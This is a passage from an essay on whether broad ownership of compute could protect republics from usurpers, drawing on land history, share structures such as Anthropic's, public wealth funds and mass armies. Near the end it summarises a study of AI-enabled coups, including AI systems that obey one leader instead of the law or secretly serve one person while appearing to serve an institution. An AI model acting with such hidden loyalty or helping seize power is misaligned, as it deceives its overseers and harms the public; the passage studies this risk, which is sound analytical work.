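After five years, the leading site's share of compute will be about a quarter of 1 per cent, even if every chip still works. A government that gave each household an equal share of the site would have to repeat the gift every few years, or the households would be left with obsolete equipment. Harrington's agrarian law could work slowly, through inheritance, because land is still useful a generation later.

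Old chips keep some of their value. Douillard reports that Google mixed two generations of chips in one training run without making the model worse, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which held the size record in 2024, now does work for Anthropic. An ageing share of compute might still earn rent and run useful models, but it would matter less and less in a contest with whoever owned the newest site, unless progress in chips and construction slowed.

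Other people can also stop compute from working. A farmer relies on rain and can save seed from one year to the next, but a data centre needs constant electricity and its owner needs new chips. Sastry and colleagues observe that a few firms dominate several key steps in the chip supply chain. Marciniak adds that AI products which appear to compete may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Even a thousand independent owners of compute in one country could all have to stop work if one company withdrew its software or one grid operator cut the power.

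Some policies would deliberately create this kind of dependence. Sastry and colleagues discuss possible ways to stop dangerous training, including chips that an authority could restrict remotely and hardware limits on how many chips can work together. They disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable, and they warn that controls on compute could concentrate power. That warning is crucial for the republican argument, because an owner whose machine works only with somebody else's permission is in much the same position as a tenant. Another of their ideas, requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run could start, fits the argument better.

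Owning land never completely protected people from this kind of pressure. Armies burned crops, and a lord who owned the only mill could pressure farmers who owned their fields. But burning a county's crops took many men, and everyone could see them.

### Water, sugar and grain

Farming has varied a good deal in how much it depends on large scale and how easily others can take what it produces. If those differences shaped politics, they are a better guide to compute than land in general is.

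An irrigated farm depends on water as well as soil, and whoever controls the canal can demand most of the farmer's crop in return for water. In *Irrigation and Autocracy*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) find that countries whose farming depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic, on a 21-point scale, than countries whose farming relied on rain. That gap is enough to separate a secure democracy from a regime that holds elections but rigs them. They find a similar pattern among regions within countries.

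Strong rulers might have built the canals, in which case autocracy would explain the irrigation. An earlier version of the study, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), deals with this by measuring how much irrigation could raise yields in each place, which depends on geography, instead of how much people irrigated. *Irrigation and Autocracy* argues that landed elites in dry areas monopolised the water and the good land, and then had the strength to resist democracy. Places that depended on irrigation also had more unequal landholding, as this explanation predicts. However, geography can affect politics in other ways, so ruling out reverse causation doesn't prove that irrigation led to autocracy.

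Someone who owns a small share of compute, like someone who owns a small part of an irrigated field, needs a steady supply from upstream. But irrigation didn't always give one person power over everyone who needed the water. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had governed for long periods under rules they made themselves. For more than five centuries, for example, farmers near Valencia have elected the officials who run their canals. These farmers could see when a neighbor took water out of turn, but the users of a trillion-parameter model can't easily tell what its operators are doing with it.

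Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff's *Factor Endowments, Institutions, and Differential Paths of Growth among New World Economies* (1997) compares colonies that grew sugar with those that grew wheat. Cane spoils within a day or two of cutting, so a grower needs a costly mill close by. Small farms couldn't process their own cane, and large estates with enslaved workers had the advantage. In wheat, large farms had little advantage over a family with a plough. Engerman and Sokoloff argue that sugar colonies became extremely unequal and that their elites then wrote laws to keep power and schooling to themselves, while the northern United States and Canada gave more people land and the vote.

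In Barbados, for example, many English settlers had small tobacco and cotton farms in the 1630s. Sugar arrived in the 1640s, and within a few decades large plantations had taken over most of the island. Small farms could no longer compete, although the law still allowed anyone to own one.

The evidence for the wider theory is mixed. Nathan Nunn tested it across the Americas in 2008 and found that places with more slavery later became poorer, but that slavery on large plantations did no more lasting economic harm than other forms of slavery. This weakens the case that large scale caused the harm, though Nunn studied incomes, not seizures of power.

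A frontier training site is like the sugar mill, and households that run finished models are like the cane growers. But households are less dependent than the growers, who needed the mill at every harvest, because they can keep using a downloaded model even after its maker goes out of business. A household needs a model maker again only when it falls behind people with better models.

Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that hierarchies and states arose among early farmers whose crops were easy to seize. Cereals ripen all at once and keep for months, so a tax collector knows when to come and can measure and carry off his share. Cassava is harder to seize because farmers can leave it in the ground until they want to eat it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. The economists find that societies that relied on cereals developed more complex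 hierarchies, and that fertile land by itself had no such effect.

Sastry and colleagues describe compute as excludable, detectable and quantifiable. Its holder can shut others out, a large data centre consumes a great deal of power, and anyone can count chips and measure their speed. They say these properties help governments see who is building advanced AI, direct compute to good uses and enforce safety rules. The properties do help a lawful government, but a faction that had just taken over the ministry that oversees compute would inherit its records of sites and owners.

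Small machines in homes and libraries are more like cassava, since they are hard to find and barely worth collecting. Sastry and colleagues recommend not regulating small-scale compute at all, mainly to protect privacy. These machines are the compute that ordinary people could most easily hide from a usurper, but they can't train a frontier model.

### Property that can leave

Boix thinks democracy is safer when property is easy to move, like money, which Harrington described as "upon the wing". Voters know that a heavy tax will drive such property abroad, so they settle for a lighter one.

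Take again the unequal country where the rich earn £550 each against an average of £100, and back a coup that costs each of them £50 to avoid a tax that costs £90. Now suppose that a rich person can move his capital abroad at a cost of £40. If voters want him to stay, they can't set a tax that costs him more than that:

£40 ÷ (£550 − £100) ≈ 9 per cent

At 9 per cent he loses about £40, and the coup is no longer worth £50 to him. The country is just as unequal as before, but the rich have less reason to overthrow its government. If compute is mobile in this way, narrow ownership of it may be less dangerous than narrow ownership of land, and comparisons with Salvadoran coffee estates will exaggerate the threat.

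Compute is only partly mobile. A company can send a computing job to another continent in seconds and ship chips in a few days, but it can't move a power station or a grid connection that took years to get. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the cost of Huawei's 170-megawatt site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion, and an owner would be reluctant to abandon such an expensive site. Because owners can't move their sites, they have the same reason as landowners to care who governs the country.

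Investment in new sites is far more mobile. Marciniak points out that a few large buyers of electricity can influence a region's plans for its grid while remaining free to go elsewhere. In Boix's theory, this mobility calms politics because it limits what voters can take. A republican would notice that it does so by letting a few owners threaten everyone else with leaving.

Mobility also makes broad ownership harder to establish. Harrington's landowners could obey the agrarian law or fight it, but they couldn't move their land abroad. The owners of compute could respond to a similar law by building their next site in another country, and at the present rate of growth that site would soon matter more than their existing ones.

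## Whether broad shareholding gives control, and whether it lasts

A household can do nothing with seven watts of a data centre, so a country that wanted every household to own frontier compute would have to hand out shares in whole sites or in the companies that run them. The income would be easy to divide, but somebody would have to decide for all the owners how to use the chips, because a chip that is training a model can't answer questions at the same time. The owners could hardly make those decisions in person, because a meeting at which each of America's 133 million households spoke for one second would last more than four years.

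A company's shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers. By law the managers serve the shareholders, but shareholders in a large company seldom have much control over them.

### Owners who don't decide

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means concluded that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder had a big enough stake to challenge them. These manager-controlled companies held 58 per cent of the 200 companies' combined wealth. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T held 0.7 per cent of its stock. Only about one in nine of the 200 companies had a majority owner.

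Managers had this power because they ran the elections. They chose the candidates and sent out the voting forms at the company's expense, and most shareholders either signed the forms or ignored them. When John D. Rockefeller Jr. set out to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929, he needed a long and expensive campaign to win, even though he owned nearly 15 per cent of the shares and the chairman was involved in a national bribery scandal.

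Small shareholders have good reason not to monitor managers. Someone with $2,000 of stock in a $2 trillion company owns a billionth of it. If the managers waste $10 billion, her share of the loss is $10, too little to justify spending an evening reading the company's accounts.

When a company's shares pass to a million people, none of them gets anything to run, and the existing managers have less to fear from the owners. Harrington expected broad ownership to spread control, as it did when a lord's estate passed to a thousand farmers and each got a field to run.

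Since then, investment funds have gathered many of these scattered shares together again. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, two law professors, calculated in 2019 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Savers in these funds get the earnings, but the fund managers usually decide how to vote. Bebchuk and Hirst argue that the managers have little reason to confront a company, because rival funds that own the same shares would gain just as much.

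Many founders don't need to rely on shareholders' apathy, because they hold special shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Reuters' *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41 per cent of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Investors in technology companies with several classes of share have not suffered, since these companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

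### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The listing valued it at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, set out who would control the company. Its five classes of shares almost completely separate the right to earnings from the right to vote.

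| Class | Holder | Earnings | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
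| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

The trust is a group of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), it could at first choose one of five directors. The share of directors it could choose grew as time passed and the company raised money. Whoever holds the Class F share decides most other questions, including who fills the rest of the board.

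Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote every other shareholder on the matters the share covers. Lichtenberg adds that when most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, which is when the public's votes count most. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

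The founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Doing so would broaden ownership without changing control, because they would keep the Class F share, which carries no earnings.

Anthropic's listing did little to spread ownership. The 980 million shares on sale were 5 to 6 per cent of the company. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of them for small investors, so together they could buy little more than 1 per cent of the company.

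Anthropic defends the arrangement as a way to keep investors from forcing it to put profit ahead of its public mission. The arrangement also blocks one kind of seizure, because a foreign government or a billionaire could buy every share on the market and still lose the vote. But this protection depends on trusting a small group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left.

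The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This resembles Harrington's rotation, except that directors don't have to leave office between terms.

Legal control can also fail when employees won't cooperate. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on boards that can override investors for the sake of a mission. Only three companies have had such a board, and Anthropic is the only one of them that has not yet had a serious breakdown.

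Owners without votes can still have influence. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they are among the partners from which Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing. A company that supplies another's chips can press its views without a shareholder vote.

### Customers

A customer has even less say than a shareholder. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, complain that the public has no vote on OpenAI's board, or on whether Anthropic and Google design their models to hold people's attention or to be accurate. A dissatisfied customer can switch to another company, but that company's owners will also make these decisions without her.

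Customers can also lose access suddenly. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for everyone after the Trump administration abruptly imposed export controls on them (Huddleston and DeHaven, *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, 2026). Businesses that had built their work around those models had no part in either decision. Voting shares in Anthropic would not have protected them, because the order came from the government.

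### Holding shares for the public

A government that wanted citizens to own part of the AI industry could give each of them shares, put the shares in a fund that pays out the earnings but doesn't vote, or put them in a fund that votes. Personal shares would mostly add small votes to companies where small votes have very little effect on decisions, and citizens could sell them.

Alaska has the best-known fund that pays citizens directly. Since 1982 it has used earnings from its invested oil money to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which began at $1,000 and reached $3,284 in 2022. Residents can't sell their claims, so ownership stays evenly spread, but they can't vote the fund's shares. They don't have a secure right to the money either. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature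 must approve the payment, like any other spending.

Alaskans fought the cuts to their dividend in 2018 by electing Mike Dunleavy governor. He had promised to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost, but the legislature never approved the repayment. The dividend gave voters a reason to organise in its defence, but it did not give them the power to make the state pay.

Norway's fund sends its money to the government's budget instead of to individuals. Wilkins and Tucker point out that it uses its votes to limit executives' pay and press companies on emissions. But it isn't allowed to hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any one company, so it can complain to managers but can't run a company by itself.

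The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that at least 23 US states already run smaller funds, with $332 billion in total. The Washington Post's *How Trump’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Could Solve a Tax Problem* (2025) proposes replacing the corporate income tax with nonvoting shares that companies would issue to a national fund. The public would get a share of profits, but control of the companies would not change hands.

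Bernie Sanders's bill is meant both to give the public half the votes in large AI companies and to pay citizens, and those aims may conflict. His $7 trillion fund could pay out up to $350 billion a year. Wilkins and Tucker, who support the idea, expect the shares to bring in only tens of billions in dividends. If dividends came to $50 billion, paying the full amount would mean selling $300 billion of shares a year:

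$300 billion ÷ $7 trillion ≈ 4.3 per cent

At that rate the fund would sell half its shares in about 16 years, and its votes would fall from half the total to a quarter. It could keep its votes only by paying people much less.

### Who casts the public's votes

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a voting fund would give its power to whoever controlled the government. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, notes that the Trump administration has already taken or announced stakes in more than 20 companies. Once both parties accept such stakes, DeHaven writes, "the remaining fight is only over which party gets to exercise the power". DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska are poor models for an AI fund because they invested money from resources the state already owned or controlled, rather than taking half of private companies.

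Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* that if the government owned shares in a company, a president could pressure the company for political reasons and claim to be protecting the taxpayers' investment. Regulators might be lenient with a company whose share price mattered to the Treasury, and a government with influence over AI models might limit criticism of itself or gain access to users' data. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned of "corporate-government fusion", according to Fortune (2026). Huddleston and DeHaven also note that when the Treasury held shares in General Motors and Chrysler after the 2008 financial crisis, both companies faced political lobbying over which plants and dealerships to close.

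A government can put heavy pressure on companies without owning them. Huddleston and DeHaven give the example of the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its product. Anthropic could challenge that label in court, but it would have far more trouble challenging a shareholder who voted against its directors.

Wilkins and Tucker, who work at the progressive Roosevelt Institute, reply that a few executives already make these decisions with no public vote. They want Congress to oversee the government's shareholder votes as it oversees regulation, and they want rules against corruption. They admit that a government might use its seats to enrich the president's family, but they don't think the danger justifies waiting for a better government. They point out that in the 1930s Franklin Roosevelt took over a modest lending agency from the Hoover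 administration and used it to build much of the New Deal.

Wilkins and Tucker argue that public stakes get quick results, citing the Trump administration, which made US Steel reopen an Illinois plant that employed union workers within months of gaining partial control of the company. The example also counts against them because, by their own account, public debate played little or no part in the administration's deals. Their safeguard, oversight by Congress, also depends on a Congress willing to stand up to the president, and executive aggrandizement usually begins by weakening the legislature or filling it with loyalists. Such oversight may therefore be adequate against ordinary corruption, but it is likely to fail against a party that is taking over the state.

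Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but worry about a different kind of capture. A government that owned half of a chipmaker would want the company's sales to grow as much as any other investor would, and might relax the rules to help. They cite Norway, where they think the sovereign wealth fund's stakes in oil companies have held back climate action.

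That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Norway would depend on oil even without the fund. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and directly owns two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. The Norwegian parliament's decision in November 2025 to suspend the fund's ethical rules for selling shares supports the argument better. Parliament acted partly because the finance minister feared that the fund might have to sell its holdings in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

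Sanders and Schneier would use taxes to share the money and a "public option" to influence the technology. Public institutions would build and run their own AI models, and private companies would have to match them to keep their customers. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss universities trained on public supercomputers. They concede that it can't compete with the leading models on performance, which means few people would switch to it for demanding work.

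A public model would give people an alternative if a private company cut them off, but no say over that company. A government could also abuse a model it ran. Apertus reduces this risk because its makers published it openly, so a later government couldn't recall the copies.

### Russian vouchers

Any of these schemes could start with broad ownership and lose it. In October 1992 Russia began giving each of its roughly 148 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it in an investment fund or sell it.

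Within months a voucher sold for around half its face value, or roughly $10. At that price all the vouchers together were worth about $1.5 billion, although they were supposed to buy a large part of Russian industry. Prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, and many families had lost their savings, so selling a voucher for food was a sensible choice. Other people handed their vouchers to investment funds. About 600 funds collected roughly a third of all vouchers, and many went bust or disappeared with the money.

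By the middle of 1994, Russia had privatised about 15,000 companies. Most had chosen a scheme that let managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the shares on favourable terms. Formally, the country had tens of millions of new owners. Workers could have controlled many of the companies by voting together, but they generally left decisions to their managers, who often bought up their shares.

Giving people shares that they could sell, which RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) blames for Russia's oligarchy, was only part of the cause. Several of the biggest fortunes came from shares that the state had kept, and a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that. In 1995 the government pledged stakes in its best companies as security for bank loans, didn't repay the loans, and let the lenders run the auctions. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank got 78 per cent of the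 oil company Yukos for about $310 million, and within two years the stock market valued Yukos at several billion dollars.

The oligarchs helped pay for Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, which fits the fear that concentrated wealth buys power. But their property didn't protect them from the next president. In 2003 Vladimir Putin's government arrested Khodorkovsky, then the richest man in Russia, and most of his oil company, Yukos, ended up with a state company.

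### Shares that nobody may sell

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples by giving 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new Alaska Native corporations, most of them regional or village companies. About 80,000 people enrolled, and most received 100 shares in a regional corporation. They could vote their shares and leave them to their heirs, but they couldn't sell them for 20 years.

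As the deadline approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the companies and the land with them. In 1988 Congress changed the law so that the ban on selling shares continued unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it. More than fifty years after the settlement, Native shareholders still own the regional corporations. The settlement also made each regional corporation share 70 per cent of its timber and mineral income with the others, so the ones with oil didn't become much richer than the rest.

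Shareholders kept their shares, but the economist Steve Colt calculated that the regional corporations lost about $380 million on their businesses between 1973 and 1993, or some 80 per cent of the cash they began with. Shareholders who couldn't sell had no way to leave a badly managed company. Children born after 1971 received no shares unless they inherited them or their corporation voted to issue new ones, as several did.

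RadicalxChange draws a similar lesson and wants a public trust to own AI models and never sell them. The trust would license companies to operate the models. Each company would declare a price for its licence, pay a regular fee based on that price, and have to sell the licence to any approved operator who offered that price. If a licence was worth $100 billion and the fee was 2 per cent a year, a company that declared the full value would pay $2 billion a year. Declaring $50 billion would save it $1 billion a year, but another approved operator could then buy the licence for half its value.

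RadicalxChange admits that the highest bidder may be the operator who would exploit the model most ruthlessly. In another version, only the government could force a sale, as in Taiwan's system for valuing land between 1954 and 1977. The government could then take the model from any company it disliked, provided it could pay.

### Small differences over forty years

Ownership can also concentrate without fraud or forced sales. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can do all work, ownership will concentrate almost without limit unless governments redistribute capital.

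Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich get richer because they save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as the rich accumulated more of them, each hammer earned less and workers earned more. If robots could use the hammers, this would no longer happen. Capital could keep multiplying without losing its value, and nearly all income would go to its owners.

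American households would enter such an economy with very unequal shares. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the wealthiest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of households' publicly traded stock, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would add nothing to an automated economy.

The rich also have better investments to choose from. Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, and most people can't buy into them. Anthropic's listing has let small investors in, but only after the company was worth about $1.5 trillion and earlier investors had made enormous gains.

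A small difference in returns grows with time. Suppose two people each invest $1,000 for 40 years and spend none of it. One earns 10 per cent a year and ends up with about $45,000, while the other earns 12 per cent and has about $93,000:

(1.12 ÷ 1.10)^40 ≈ 2.1

Now suppose automation triples both returns, to 30 and 36 per cent. Both become very rich, but the gap is much wider:

(1.36 ÷ 1.30)^40 ≈ 6.1

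This could undo a perfectly equal distribution. If everyone starts with the same amount and a tenth of the population earns the higher return, that tenth owns about 19 per cent of all capital after 40 years in the slower economy and 40 per cent in the faster one. It would own three-quarters, Harrington's threshold for secure rule by a few, after roughly 180 years in the slower economy and 73 years in the faster one.

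Spending has the same effect as a lower return. A household that earns 36 per cent but spends six percentage points of it falls behind one that earns the same and reinvests everything, and a household with no wages would have to spend something. Giving everyone equally good investments would therefore not be enough to keep ownership equal.

Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, higher taxes on large inheritances, and perhaps a sum of money for every newborn. They argue that only redistributing capital, not sharing income, would keep power widely spread. But they concede that concentration is efficient when large investors earn higher returns, because small owners would gain by handing their capital to a few large ones for part of the earnings. The small owners would then have more income but, like the shareholders Berle and Means described, little control over their capital.

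Critics doubt several steps of this argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) replies that capital's share of income may rise a long way but could stop at, say, 70 per cent. The faster AI improves, the faster existing machines become obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so $100 of chips must earn $30 a year just to pay for replacements, and investors want a few dollars more. Capital would stop growing when new machines no longer earned that much. Albrecht adds that while production still needs workers, a tax on capital would reduce investment and so lower their wages.

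That is a good argument against the most extreme version of the forecast, but it concerns how income divides between capital and labour. If capital took 70 per cent of income, some owners could still earn 12 per cent while others earned 10.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz disputes Trammell and Patel's assumptions that people will still own the capital, that they will control the AI systems that manage it, and that everyone will respect property rights however large the fortunes become. He thinks none of this is likely in a world where AI outperforms people at everything. A capital tax also needs a government that can collect it from people far stronger than itself. If Mowshowitz is right, owning shares might protect citizens no better than receiving a dividend, since both depend on someone else choosing to honour them.

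### An agrarian law for compute

Harrington limited how much land a person could buy or inherit. A law to keep compute widely held would have to limit voting power before wealth, because Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their shares and still keep their majority of the votes. It would also have to cover contracts to rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so a limit on owning chips would miss two of the most important companies.

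The limit would also have to be a share of total computing capacity, which grows so fast that a fixed number of chips would soon be too low a limit. Officials would have to check holdings every year or so. They would also have to find the real owner behind each company, since Hume's objection about land held in other people's names applies even more strongly to shell companies.

Resale would need limits, as in Alaska, and so would reinvestment. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring very rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, though Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could define spending well enough to enforce this. New generations would need shares, and the state would need a limit too, like Norway's 10 per cent rule.

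Scale is the hardest problem. Harrington's limit ensured that no one held more than one five-thousandth of the land. The world has computing power equal to roughly 20 million H100 chips, so the same fraction would be:

20,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 4,000 chips

Meta used four times that many chips to train Llama 3, which is now an old model. Nobody who obeyed such a limit could build a frontier system alone. Owners would have to pool their chips and appoint someone to run them, and a law that limited only what each person owned would not restrict that manager's power.

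## Whether owners could resist when force is automated

Someone would have to enforce any limit on compute, if necessary against people with soldiers. Harrington expected landowners to enforce the limit on land themselves, because in Oceana they carried the weapons, fed the army and paid the taxes. A usurper who drove them off their land would lose his soldiers and his income.

A farmer worked the field he owned and fought alongside his neighbours, so his ownership was hard to separate from his usefulness. But a citizen can own a share of a data centre without working there, guarding it or knowing where it is. If usurpers used to fail because they needed people's labour and obedience, giving those people shares in the machines that replace them may not restore that protection.

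### Mass armies and political rights

In *Forged Through Fire*, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that the modern democratic republic came from wars that required both manpower and money (quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2017). They write that governments desperate for soldiers "may be forced to pay more attention to the common man" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). The poor supplied most of the men and gained votes, while the rich supplied much of the money and kept their property. They ask whether that bargain will last once the masses matter less to a country's defence.

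The timing fits in several countries. About two in five British men had no vote in 1914. In 1918, after conscripting millions, Parliament dropped the property test for men and gave the vote to nearly all who had lacked it. These men gained political power without first gaining property, which Harrington's rule doesn't explain.

Mass war also changed who owned what. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage's study of inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, found little evidence that extending the vote led to heavy taxes on inherited wealth, but very strong evidence that mobilising a mass army did. The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation* reports a similar pattern for income tax from their later book. In advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, they argue that people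 accept such taxes as compensation when the state has created an inequality, as it does when it conscripts some people while others stay home and profit.

The historian Walter Scheidel goes further in *The Great Leveler* (2017), arguing that only mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever reduced inequality by much. In Japan, for example, the richest 1 per cent's share of income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945. His evidence for earlier centuries is often indirect. Inequality also fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without any of these disasters, though by much less.

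If these scholars are right, mass armies may explain part of the statistical link between equality and democracy. A state that needed millions of soldiers had reason both to tax the rich and to give poor men the vote. Equality and democracy would then appear together in the data even if widespread ownership did nothing to protect elections.

Military service has often failed to bring rights, though. Hitler and Stalin raised enormous armies without sharing power. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States* argues that American military capacity has often threatened democracy, and that the main exceptions came when federal troops protected Black citizens' rights after the Civil War and during the civil rights movement. David Rousseau's *War and Rights* describes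 an opposing theory, the "garrison state", in which a serious foreign threat turns a country into an autocracy.

The distribution of wealth seems to affect what people get in return for fighting. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the resources to prevent it. A defender of broad ownership can therefore argue that it helps soldiers get more in return for fighting, provided the state still needs soldiers.

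States already need fewer soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measures the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have stripped the surrounding land of food and starved. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and some states eventually had a tenth of their people in the military. Governments could now bring soldiers food from far away, which weakened Harrington's link between local land and military force. After about 1970, when long-range weapons became more precise, armies shrank. Onorato and colleagues are more confident that railways enlarged armies than that missiles shrank them, because governments rarely built extra track in expectation of war but may have acquired missiles for reasons connected with the size of their armies.

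### Replacing the people who refuse

Even a small army consists of people who can refuse an order. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The regular army's commanders wouldn't fight them, so the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped trains and electricity. He gave up after four days. Most of the strikers owned very little, but Kapp couldn't govern without their work.

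Suppose a plot needs fifty people to cooperate, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, whatever the others do. The chance that all fifty cooperate is:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5 per cent

If machines cut the number to five, it becomes:

0.9^5 ≈ 59 per cent

Real people tend to join or refuse together because they watch one another, so the true odds could be very different. Still, a plotter who needs fewer people faces fewer possible refusals, and each member of a smaller group has more to gain, as the pillage arithmetic showed.

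In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and strikers, a very small group or even one person might seize power, including in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- AI systems in the army or government could obey one leader instead of the law.
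- AI systems could secretly serve one person while appearing to serve an institution.
- A few people could have sole use of the most capable AI.

All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the two that concern loyalty also require governments to put such AI in important positions. AI has improved quickly since then, but soldiers can still refuse to fire even if a model does an analyst's job, so much depends on how far armies let machines use force without soldiers. Forethought expects military competition to rush governments into this. But generals have a reason to hold back, because they would be vulnerable if their weapons obeyed someone else.

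The effect of broad ownership depends on whether citizens hold shares in a few companies or many owners run their own systems.

| Risk | Citizens hold shares in a few companies | Many independent owners run their own systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | No direct effect, because the army decides whom its machines obey | Little effect, unless the army has to buy from several owners |
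| AI with a secret loyalty | Little effect, because shareholders can't inspect the models | Some help, because rivals can check one another's work |
| Sole use of the best AI | Little effect, because managers control access | Most help, if the owners' systems are nearly as capable as the best |

Forethought accepts that different groups could keep one another in check if everyone could use the strongest AI, but doubts that access will be this broad by default. Rising costs, the leading developer's growing advantage and government centralisation could leave very few frontier developers. Within each, a few executives or officials might get access that nobody else has, even if the company has a million shareholders.

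Its remedies therefore concern rules and oversight more than property. It recommends that military AI follow the law, that many people share control of it, and that governments buy it from several independent developers. Most capabilities would be open to the public, but dangerous ones, such as weapons research, would be restricted and overseen by several official bodies. Legislators from every major party would have access to information about the most advanced systems. The people sharing control and oversight could check one another without owning any compute, while ordinary owners might have no access to the capabilities that matter most in a coup.

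### States that don't need their citizens

A government might also neglect its people even if no one seized power. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and partly because citizens can threaten a ruler's position through votes or revolt. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, spending on people would no longer pay for itself.

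Drago and Laine compare this with countries that depend on oil or minerals. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a person each year, and each had a single autocrat throughout. Of every thousand children born in Oman, 159 died young in 1971 and nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the number fell from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats share resource wealth when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan fought a rebellion in the province of Dhofar until 1975.

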